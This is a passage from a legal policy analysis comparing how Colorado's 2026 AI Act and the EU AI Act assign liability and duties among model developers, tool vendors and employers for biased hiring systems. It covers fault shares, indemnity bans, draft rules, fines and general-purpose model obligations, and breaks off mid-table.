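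The next clause requires courts to divide fault among deployers and developers according to "their relative fault for the violation". The Act does not define fault, which could cause trouble because a practice can be discriminatory in effect even if nobody intended that or was careless. A court cannot assign a share to the applicant unless existing law already allows it. The section also creates no joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits, so in most cases each company can expect to pay only its own share.

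For a developer to be liable under this section, the deployer must also have used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and the system must have materially influenced the decision. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions, including its decision to use the system in any other way.

The seventh clause voids any term that requires a developer or deployer to cover liability for the other's own violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, or to defend the other in court against such liability. It applies to contracts for using a system in consequential decisions and to any other contract between a developer and a deployer.

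The Act makes an exception for unintended uses. If an employer uses a hiring tool for something the vendor never intended, the employer's promise to indemnify the vendor is valid, provided the vendor supplied the required documents. Strangely, the clause limiting the developer's liability lacks this condition. A vendor that sent no documents therefore loses its indemnity for an unintended use but, as the Act is written, still owes no damages for that use.

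Both companies may insure themselves against these claims. The section also preserves any other liability they have under state law, and the Act does not change product liability law, which matters in the pharmacy case.

### Enforcement and the sixty-day cure

The attorney general, who alone enforces the documentation and notice duties, can skip the sixty-day cure period for knowing or repeated violations. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads the cure period as delaying only civil penalties, which would let the attorney general seek a court order immediately. That reading is hard to reconcile with the signed text, which requires notice before "any enforcement action".

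From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year the number of actions brought against developers and deployers and the number of cure periods offered. Both the cure period and the reporting requirement end on 1 January 2030, so legislators will probably see only two reports before companies lose the right to cure.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of a full-time employee. The duties apply for only half of that year, but the money still won't pay for many investigations.

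Even with more staff, the attorney general would have no grounds under the Act to pursue a developer that disclosed its model's bias and did nothing else. A developer that fails to disclose a known bias can cure the violation by disclosing it. The incentive to repair the model therefore has to come from discrimination suits.

### The hiring and dismissal cases

Suppose half of the $2 million of yearly harm in the hiring example leads to awards under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and courts treat both the vendor and the model developer as developers. Whether either one makes its fix depends on its share of the fault and on whether a court would still find it at fault afterward.

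| Company | Yearly cost of its fix | Share of fault needed if the fix leaves its share unchanged | Share of fault needed if the fix clears it of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $300,000 | 37.5% | 30% |
| One vendor | $100,000 | No share is enough | 50% |
| One employer | $12,000 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

The model developer faces awards totaling $1 million, of which it pays $400,000 if its share is 40%. Fixing the model would remove four-fifths of the harm and reduce that payment to $80,000, even if the developer's share stays the same. The fix would therefore save $320,000, which is more than it costs. If the developer's share is 25%, it pays $250,000 without the fix. That is less than the fix would cost, so the developer does better to leave the model alone.

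A 40% share of the fault is a lot to expect for a model developer two steps away from the employer that rejected the applicant. If the developer falls outside the definition or the limit on intended uses protects it, its share is zero and the vendor and employer divide the fault. The vendor may then have enough reason to prevent the harm, but its fix costs more than the developer's.

The Act handles the dismissal case better. If the vendor didn't intend, market or configure its hiring tool for choosing whom to dismiss, it owes no damages under section 6-1-1707 and the employer bears the loss. That is the right result when only the employer knows about the new use.

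That argument is less convincing if vendors know that many customers do the same thing. A vendor that knows dismissals are a harmful use must warn against them in its documents but, as under the 2024 Act, doesn't have to make the tool safe for them. After giving the warning, it can even ask customers to indemnify it. An applicant's lawyer might have some success relying on the word "configured" if the tool's settings included an option for existing staff.

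### Terms of use and the model developer's share

A model developer can often bring its share to zero by prohibiting the use of its model for hiring decisions in its terms of use, as long as the rest of its conduct matches the prohibition.

The terms are evidence that the company did not intend or contract for the use, which helps it under both the component definition and the limit on liability. Under section 6-1-1707, only the developer's own conduct counts, so a vendor's advertisements for a hiring tool do not expose the model developer to liability. The Act does not require the model developer to monitor its customers or enforce its terms. Adding a sentence to a contract costs almost nothing, whereas the repair in the hiring example costs $300,000 a year.

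But the tests are lists of alternatives, so meeting any one is enough. A company that prohibits hiring decisions in its terms but advertises its model to recruiters has still marketed it for that use. Signing a contract to supply a résumé-screening product, or helping a vendor set up the model to rank candidates, also counts. Because so much depends on the wording, Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026) calls it "critical" for developers to state their intended uses clearly in their documentation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon advise businesses to define the AI activities clearly in their contracts with developers, for the same reason.

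A defender of the Act could say that a model developer that wants revenue from hiring tools should have to accept those uses and a share of the fault, and that one that does not want the risk can give up the customers. This argument holds if a developer that prohibits hiring uses in its terms actually loses those customers. If vendors keep building hiring tools despite the terms and the developer keeps collecting their fees, it has the revenue without the liability. The Act depends heavily on courts looking past the terms to what the developer actually sold, and its wording allows them to do this only when the developer's own marketing, documents, configuration or contracts contradict those terms.

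### What the ban on indemnities adds

Without the ban, fault shares might matter very little. A vendor with a strong market position could make every employer promise to cover the vendor's share, and a large employer could demand the same from a small vendor. A company found at fault would then have no reason to change anything. Under the Act, each company must bear the share the court assigns it, except for what insurance covers. Insurance also weakens the incentive to change, unless the premium rises with the risk.

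The ban also blocks some useful bargains. Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault on an employer that would have to spend $1.20 to prevent each dollar of harm, while the vendor could prevent it for 50 cents. If the vendor could promise to cover the employer's share of the liability, the vendor would have a stronger reason to prevent the harm, and the employer might pay extra for the promise. The ban also voids that promise, because it would cover liability for the employer's own acts.

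The ban may not reach the contract between the model developer and the vendor. Under the Act, they are either two developers or a developer and a company outside the definition, so their contract is not a "contract between a developer and deployer". The ban would apply only if the contract counted as one for using the technology in consequential decisions, and a model developer whose terms prohibit such decisions would deny that. The ban works best between vendor and employer. In the hiring example, the model developer can make the cheapest fix, but an indemnity from the vendor might still protect it.

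The ban is also limited to liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. If an applicant sues only under federal law, the Act does not void an indemnity for that claim.

### The attorney general's draft rules

The Act requires the attorney general to write rules on the explanations, corrections and human review that deployers owe, and allows him to write others. His first draft, dated 11 August 2026, tried to ensure that information from model developers reached the customers of vendors who build on their models. In its example, a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models would have to obtain the developer documentation for those models "to the extent possible". If it sold the application for consequential decisions, it would also have to pass the documentation on to its customers.

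This would help when the model developer has written the documents. However, the draft rule covered only documentation created under the Act, and a model developer outside the definition has no duty to create any. The draft also mistakenly cited the section on deployers' notices instead of the one on developers' documents. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked the department to confirm that ordinary configuration of a vendor's system does not turn a deployer into a developer. That seems right, because the Act's wording requires a change in what the system is for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* had earlier asked for guidance limiting the responsibility of a developer that supplies a general-purpose system.

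The August draft offered two tests of when a system "materially influences" a decision. Both presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the company rebut the presumption. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) predicted that companies would find it easier to escape the Act under the second test. The attorney general chose the second test for his interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw, who wrote the Chamber's comments on that draft.

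The Chamber supported that choice but objected to what remained of the presumption. The October draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output concerns the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the system. He adds that the presumption removes a reason to have human review.

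He is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the employer knows how its staff use the rankings and an outsider does not, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. Under the draft, the employer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. Employers may want to be careful with this argument, because if the ranking did not influence the decision, the vendor is not liable under section 6-1-1707 either, and the employer must defend the decision alone.

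The Chamber also objects to what deployers would have to find out from their suppliers. The October draft would make deployers name the sources of personal data, including particular data brokers, and would presume that they know the source of any information a vendor uses for them. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for businesses with many suppliers and wants them to disclose categories of sources instead. The presumption would give employers a reason to question vendors before buying, although an employer with little bargaining power may not get an answer.

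He also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties under them. The attorney general had said only that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups made similar requests at the hearing on 26 October.

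Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organization, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's issues. The three groups called the rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Both she and the Chamber were arguing mainly about deployers. Stricter rules on notices and review would give more applicants the information they need to sue, which could eventually put pressure on developers. But the attorney general cannot use those rules to add a duty to repair a model, because the legislature left that duty out.

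The Act sets 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the required rules. As of 6 December 2026, the attorney general appeared not to have published a final version. Cozen O'Connor had warned in June that companies might not see one until close to the Act's effective date.

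## The system's provider carries the main duties: high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Colorado's 2026 Act requires a vendor that knows its hiring tool is biased to tell its customers, but the EU AI Act will require the vendor, as the system's provider, to reduce the bias before putting the tool on the market. The EU Act gives employers that use the tool fewer duties and deals separately with the company that developed the model.

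### The product-safety reasoning

Under EU product-safety law, the manufacturer must check that a product, such as a medical device, meets legal requirements before selling it. The manufacturer then declares that it does and puts the CE marking on it. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems.

Providers are well suited to these duties because they decide what a system is for, design it and can test it before it affects anyone. Their work also benefits every customer. In the hiring example, the vendor's fix costs $5,000 per customer, while an employer acting alone had to spend $12,000 for the same reduction.

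There is also a case for imposing duties before a system is sold instead of relying on lawsuits. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, for example in hiring. Applicants who can't tell will rarely sue, so a vendor can expect to pay little in damages even if its tool is badly biased.

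The Act is also meant to match the provider's duties to its abilities. Under Article 9(3), a provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information.

The reasoning works best when the provider controls everything important in the product. In the hiring example, the provider doesn't, because the model developer can remove more of the harm at a lower cost. The Act therefore puts its heaviest duties for hiring tools on the providers, even though the model developers have the better fix.

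### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and employment. The European Commission cites CV-sorting software as an example of an employment use.

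A listed system is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself, but must document the assessment and register the system. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Out-Law, said that self-assessment "significantly raises the stakes for providers", because the decision can also affect companies further along the supply chain. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, and a tool that ranks applicants by evaluating their personal data almost certainly profiles them.

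The pharmacy's customer assistant is probably not high-risk. Answering questions about medicines is not one of the listed uses, and the assistant would fall into the product group only if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

### What the provider must do

The amended text published by Osborne Clarke sets out the provider's main duties in Articles 8 to 21. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. It must first remove or reduce these risks through design, as far as technically feasible, before turning to controls, instructions and training. A provider therefore cannot simply document a bias that it could have designed out.

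Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", a word the Act does not define. The provider must also test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Testing for racial bias can require data about race, which EU privacy law restricts. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and model providers, but Article 4a expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

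Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Staff who use a hiring tool, for example, must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Other articles require automatic logs, an appropriate level of accuracy, and instructions. The instructions must cover known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

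Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which checks the AI system against all these requirements. For hiring tools such as résumé screeners, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outside review is required before sale. According to a recital in the amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), outside assessors currently have a role in only one of the uses listed in Annex III, biometric systems.

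The provider's duties continue after the sale. Article 72 requires it to collect and review experience from the system's use. If it has reason to think the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform deployers where applicable. Colorado's 2026 Act has no equivalent, and the state's 2024 Act had only a general duty of care.

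### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, an employer must use the tool according to its instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers that it is using the tool on them.

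The employer must also monitor how the tool works. If using it as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must suspend its use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. The employer must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authority and any importer or distributor. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count.

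Under both of Colorado's Acts, by contrast, an employer that discovered discrimination did not have to tell the vendor. In the EU, one employer's report could lead the vendor to correct the tool for all twenty of its customers. But the employer has to notice the problem first, which is difficult if it sees only its own applicants. Articles 20 and 26 also don't require anyone to tell the model developer, so whether the report reaches the company that could fix the problem most cheaply depends mainly on the vendor's contract.

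Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this when it buys a hiring tool.

### Article 25: when a deployer becomes the provider

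A deployer can take on all of the provider's duties by changing what it has bought. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's copy of the amended article, this happens when a company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

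A company that rebrands a system can agree by contract that somebody else will carry out the duties. The article has no such wording for the other two cases.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. An employer that adjusts settings the provider planned for therefore remains a deployer.

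| What the employer does | Who is the provider afterward |
|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's hiring tool as instructed | The vendor |
| Puts its own brand on the tool | The employer, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
| Retrains the tool on its own staff records, which the vendor had not planned for, and makes its bias worse | The employer |
| Turns a general writing assistant into a résumé screener | The employer |
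| Uses the unchanged hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss | Probably still the vendor |

In Colorado, by contrast, an employer that retrains the system remains only a deployer. The EU rule gives better incentives here because the employer caused the extra bias and can undo it.

The dismissal case is less clear. The tool was already high-risk, so the rule on changing a system's purpose does not apply, and the employer has not changed the system itself. The employer has probably only broken its duty to follow the instructions. If the vendor could reasonably foresee this use, it must evaluate the risk and mention it in the instructions, even if it prohibits the use. It is uncertain whether the vendor must also design against the risk, because Article 9(2) links the required measures to risks from the intended use, but Article 9(5) covers every risk the provider has evaluated.

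Once another company becomes the provider of a particular system, the original provider no longer has that role but must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing.

The original provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. That exception makes sense for a writing assistant, but it does not seem to fit the vendor of a hiring tool that an employer modifies, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

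### The agreement with the model developer

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the company that trained the model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide, which removes an argument model developers could have used to avoid the duty.

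Companies that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt from the agreement requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads an open-weight model for its hiring tool therefore needs an agreement with the model's developer, who may not know about the vendor. A standard license might serve as the agreement if it specified the necessary information and assistance.

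How much this helps a vendor depends on what assistance is "necessary". A vendor that cannot remove a bias without a change to the model could argue that the developer must agree to make that change. The developer could reply that the vendor should correct the rankings itself or choose another model. Article 25(4) does not settle this, and the party with more bargaining power will probably write the agreement. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, may publish template contract terms, but using them would be voluntary.

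### An employer that screens applicants with a general chatbot

Suppose an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants by their résumés. Who counts as the provider depends largely on how the chatbot's maker describes its product.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If the maker presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot is then high-risk, its maker is the provider, and the employer is only a deployer. Any limits must be clear and consistent in all of the maker's materials, so an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

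The EU draft is stricter than Colorado's approach in one respect, because the developer of a chatbot has to actively exclude hiring. In Colorado, a model developer that never mentions hiring may escape liability because it did not intend or market that use.

Most chatbot makers will probably exclude high-risk uses, because otherwise they must meet the requirements for every such use they leave open. An employer that then uses the chatbot to rank applicants arguably changes its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would have to manage the risks, examine the data, prepare the technical documentation and assess conformity. The chatbot's maker would not have to cooperate, because it had clearly excluded high-risk uses.

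The employer could argue that it has only used the chatbot, not modified it. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its own materials, and typing a request does not change those. This argument is weaker for an employer that has set up the chatbot with standing instructions and made it a regular step in recruitment. If the argument succeeds, nobody has the high-risk duties, even though the chatbot does the same job as a regulated hiring tool. The draft guidelines mention the rule on changed purposes but leave the details to later guidance.

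### Duties that a company cannot perform

The employer in this example could test the chatbot's rankings, but it could not inspect the training data or change the model. A vendor that licenses a general-purpose model has a milder version of this problem. It can check its own test data and any data it used to adapt the model, but it usually cannot vouch for the model developer's data. Article 10 does not explain what such a vendor should do.

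One reply is that an employer should not use a system to decide who gets a job unless it can show that the system treats applicants fairly. The employer can instead read the résumés itself or buy a tool from a vendor that accepts the provider's duties. Similarly, if a brake supplier refuses to share its test results, a car manufacturer has to find another supplier and can't use the refusal as an excuse for faulty brakes.

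This reply is convincing for the employer with the chatbot, because the employer chose a use that the maker had excluded and can easily stop. Stopping also prevents the harm, no matter who could best repair the model. But the reply assumes that the employer knows about Article 25. A small business whose manager pastes twenty résumés into a chatbot is unlikely to know that it may have become the provider of a high-risk system, and the duty can't prevent harm if the business doesn't know about it.

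For vendors, the reply depends more on the market. If they can choose between models, they can favor developers that supply good information. If no developer supplies it, some vendors may withdraw, but others may sell anyway after an assessment based on little information, since they assess their own tools. The model developer has no duty under these articles to repair the model for them, unless the written agreement includes one.

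### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the provider's and deployer's duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to small mid-cap companies, the next size up. It also extended these fines to breaches of the duty to help a new provider and the duty to have a written supplier agreement.

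The lower limit strongly affects incentives. In the hiring example, a vendor's fix costs $100,000 a year. If we treat dollars and euros as equal and assume that the fix removes any risk of a fine, the vendor has a reason to make the fix when the yearly chance of the maximum fine exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Vendor | Maximum fine | Chance of the maximum fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with €4 million turnover | €120,000 | 83% |
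| Small mid-cap company with €100 million turnover | €3 million | 3.3% |
| Large company with €1 billion turnover | €30 million | 0.3% |

Before the amendment, the mid-cap vendor faced a maximum fine of €15 million, so a 0.7% chance would have been enough. A fine alone is very unlikely to persuade the small vendor, particularly as authorities rarely impose the maximum. The threat of having to withdraw the tool from the market may matter more to the small vendor, especially if it sells nothing else.

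Sparing small companies from ruinous fines is reasonable. But a small vendor's tool can affect as many applicants as a large vendor's, and small vendors have the least power to get information or fixes from a model developer.

### Who enforces the duties

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. This rule has exceptions, including systems related to regulated products or critical infrastructure, and some systems provided by banks or the police. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines.

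If OpenAI sold employers in the EU a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers. A national authority that suspected OpenAI of a breach could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office would have to say within four months whether it intended to act.

Under the amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to correct it. The Office can also fine the company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

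When one company makes both the model and the hiring tool, supervision by the AI Office has the advantage that the same office can trace a biased ranking from the tool back to the model. In the original hiring example, with five independent vendors, a national authority supervises each vendor and the AI Office supervises the model developer. A national authority that discovers the bias may be able to order the vendor to stop selling the tool, but it doesn't supervise the model. The amendment requires the authorities to cooperate when the AI Office is supervising a system, but that requirement doesn't apply here because the AI Office supervises only the model.

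### The missing guidance and the delay

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing classification guidelines and published a draft late, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* noted. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The law firm warned that the exemption for listed systems without significant risk could be narrower than many providers expect. The final guidelines will not be binding, and they do not seem to have appeared by 6 December 2026.

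The Commission has also promised guidance on how the duties apply along the value chain. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the AI Office had told EU countries it would treat this subject separately. A footnote in the May draft says guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation and will cover all three ways of becoming a provider. Neither these guidelines nor separate ones on substantial modification seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, an employer that wants to screen applicants with a chatbot, or retrain a vendor's tool, has to interpret Article 25 on its own.

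Technical standards are behind schedule too. A provider that follows an official harmonized standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in development.

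The missing standards help explain why legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for hiring tools and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Requiring vendors to meet standards that did not exist would have raised their costs without making clear what they had to do. But the delay means that for another year, nobody has to meet the Act's requirements on bias in a hiring tool.

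The wait could be much longer for some tools. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new private employers. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

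This exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design. A vendor that finds a bias in an exempt tool may hesitate to fix it, because a significant redesign would subject the tool to the full duties. A tool that runs on another company's model could also lose its exemption even if the vendor does nothing, if that company replaces the model and the replacement counts as a significant change in the tool's design.

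## What the AI Act asks of the developer of a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool must reduce bias before selling the tool, even if the bias comes from a model the vendor cannot change. A separate chapter regulates the model's developer, which can change the model, but most of that chapter concerns documentation. Only developers of the most powerful models must also reduce risks, and only risks the Act classes as systemic.

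### The dispute over regulating models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were negotiating it. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would have required developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to examine their data sources for bias.

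In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers, arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. They feared that stricter rules would hold back European developers. Supporters of binding duties, including groups that represented smaller technology companies, replied that self-regulation would leave companies that build on a model with obligations they could not meet without the developer's help.

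The European Commission now gives a similar reason for the duties. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies further down the chain need to understand a model well to build it into their products and comply with the Act. There is also an argument from scale. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out that a systematic flaw in a model's training reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it.

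The three governments' argument works well for an employer that uses a hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss, because the harm comes from the use, but not for a model that ranks some groups lower in every tool built on it. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on a compromise that gave all developers of general-purpose models documentation duties and also required those with the most powerful models to manage systemic risks. The compromise dropped Parliament's proposed general duty to look for bias in the data.

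### What Article 53 requires

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, however much computation its training took.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, its copy of the amended text, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

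- keep technical documentation, including its testing process and evaluation results, for authorities that request it;
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The second duty matters most to the vendor of a hiring tool. The information the provider supplies must give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable the vendor to comply with its own obligations. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture, and what the vendor needs to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated the data.

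That list doesn't include bias, but the separate annex on documentation for the authorities mentions methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. A regulator may therefore learn about a developer's bias checks when a vendor does not. The vendor still has a good argument that the developer must disclose a known bias as a limitation, particularly because Article 10 will require the vendor to look for bias in its own data.

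The Act is less clear about what a developer must do to discover its model's limitations. Article 53 doesn't specifically require testing for bias, and a developer that never tests how its model ranks résumés has no results to share. But the wording is stricter than that of Colorado's 2026 Act, which requires developers to disclose "known" limitations. Because Article 53 has no such qualifier, the AI Office could argue that documentation that omits an obvious weakness fails to give vendors a good understanding of the model.

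The developer may withhold trade secrets and, unlike in Colorado, has no express duty to tell the vendor that it is doing so. Employers are entitled to information from the developer only if they are building a system themselves.

### The relief for open-source models

Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

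To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities and limitations. A vendor building on an open model should therefore be able to read about the model's limitations, but the developer need not tailor that information to the vendor's legal duties.

The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A developer loses the exemption if, for example, it forbids commercial use, requires an additional license once a product exceeds a certain number of users, or lets people use the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded platform. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, so an open-source developer could probably prohibit using the model for hiring decisions and keep the exemption.

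### Article 55 and systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, since the underlying risk remains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

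Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. These duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run.

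A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories also promise to answer a vendor's request for necessary further information within fourteen days, except in unusual circumstances. Another chapter covers copyright.

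The chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with systemic risk. They must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They write a framework that explains how they will evaluate their models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also say who in the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Each role needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

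Singhal objects that frameworks of this kind let developers decide which risks are tolerable, although the public bears them. Developers do set their own criteria for acceptable risk under the Code, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and need not accept the developer's conclusion. The objection is therefore stronger against purely voluntary frameworks.

A developer can refuse to sign the Code of Practice, and PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would refuse. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect what they have done. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

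### Whether a developer must repair a biased model

The AI Act almost certainly doesn't require the developer of a general-purpose model without systemic risk to remove bias from the model. Article 53 requires the developer to tell vendors about the model's limitations, such as a tendency to rank some groups lower, but nothing in that article requires it to correct the bias.

For models with systemic risk, it is harder to say whether hiring bias counts as one of those risks. The European Commission lists risks to fundamental rights as systemic risks, and discrimination by a model behind thousands of hiring tools could have a significant impact across the EU. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced models. Much smaller models can also rank résumés unfairly, so a developer could argue that this bias is an ordinary fault. That seems the better reading, unless the bias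 depends on a capability that only the most advanced models have.

The duty to report is broader than the duty to mitigate. The AI Office considers an incident reportable if a model's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to any event in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which can include discrimination in hiring. If the developer of a model with systemic risk learned of biased rankings, it might therefore have to tell the AI Office about them and about possible corrective measures, without having to carry out those measures.

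Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to mitigate a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. For an ordinary fault, it can require complete documentation.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Vendors often fine-tune a general-purpose model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes the vendor the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it does so only if the fine-tuning significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

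A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for making small changes. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model.

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training computation of many language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A vendor then fine-tunes it on 100,000 examples from recruitment, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That comes to 300 million tokens.

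| | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
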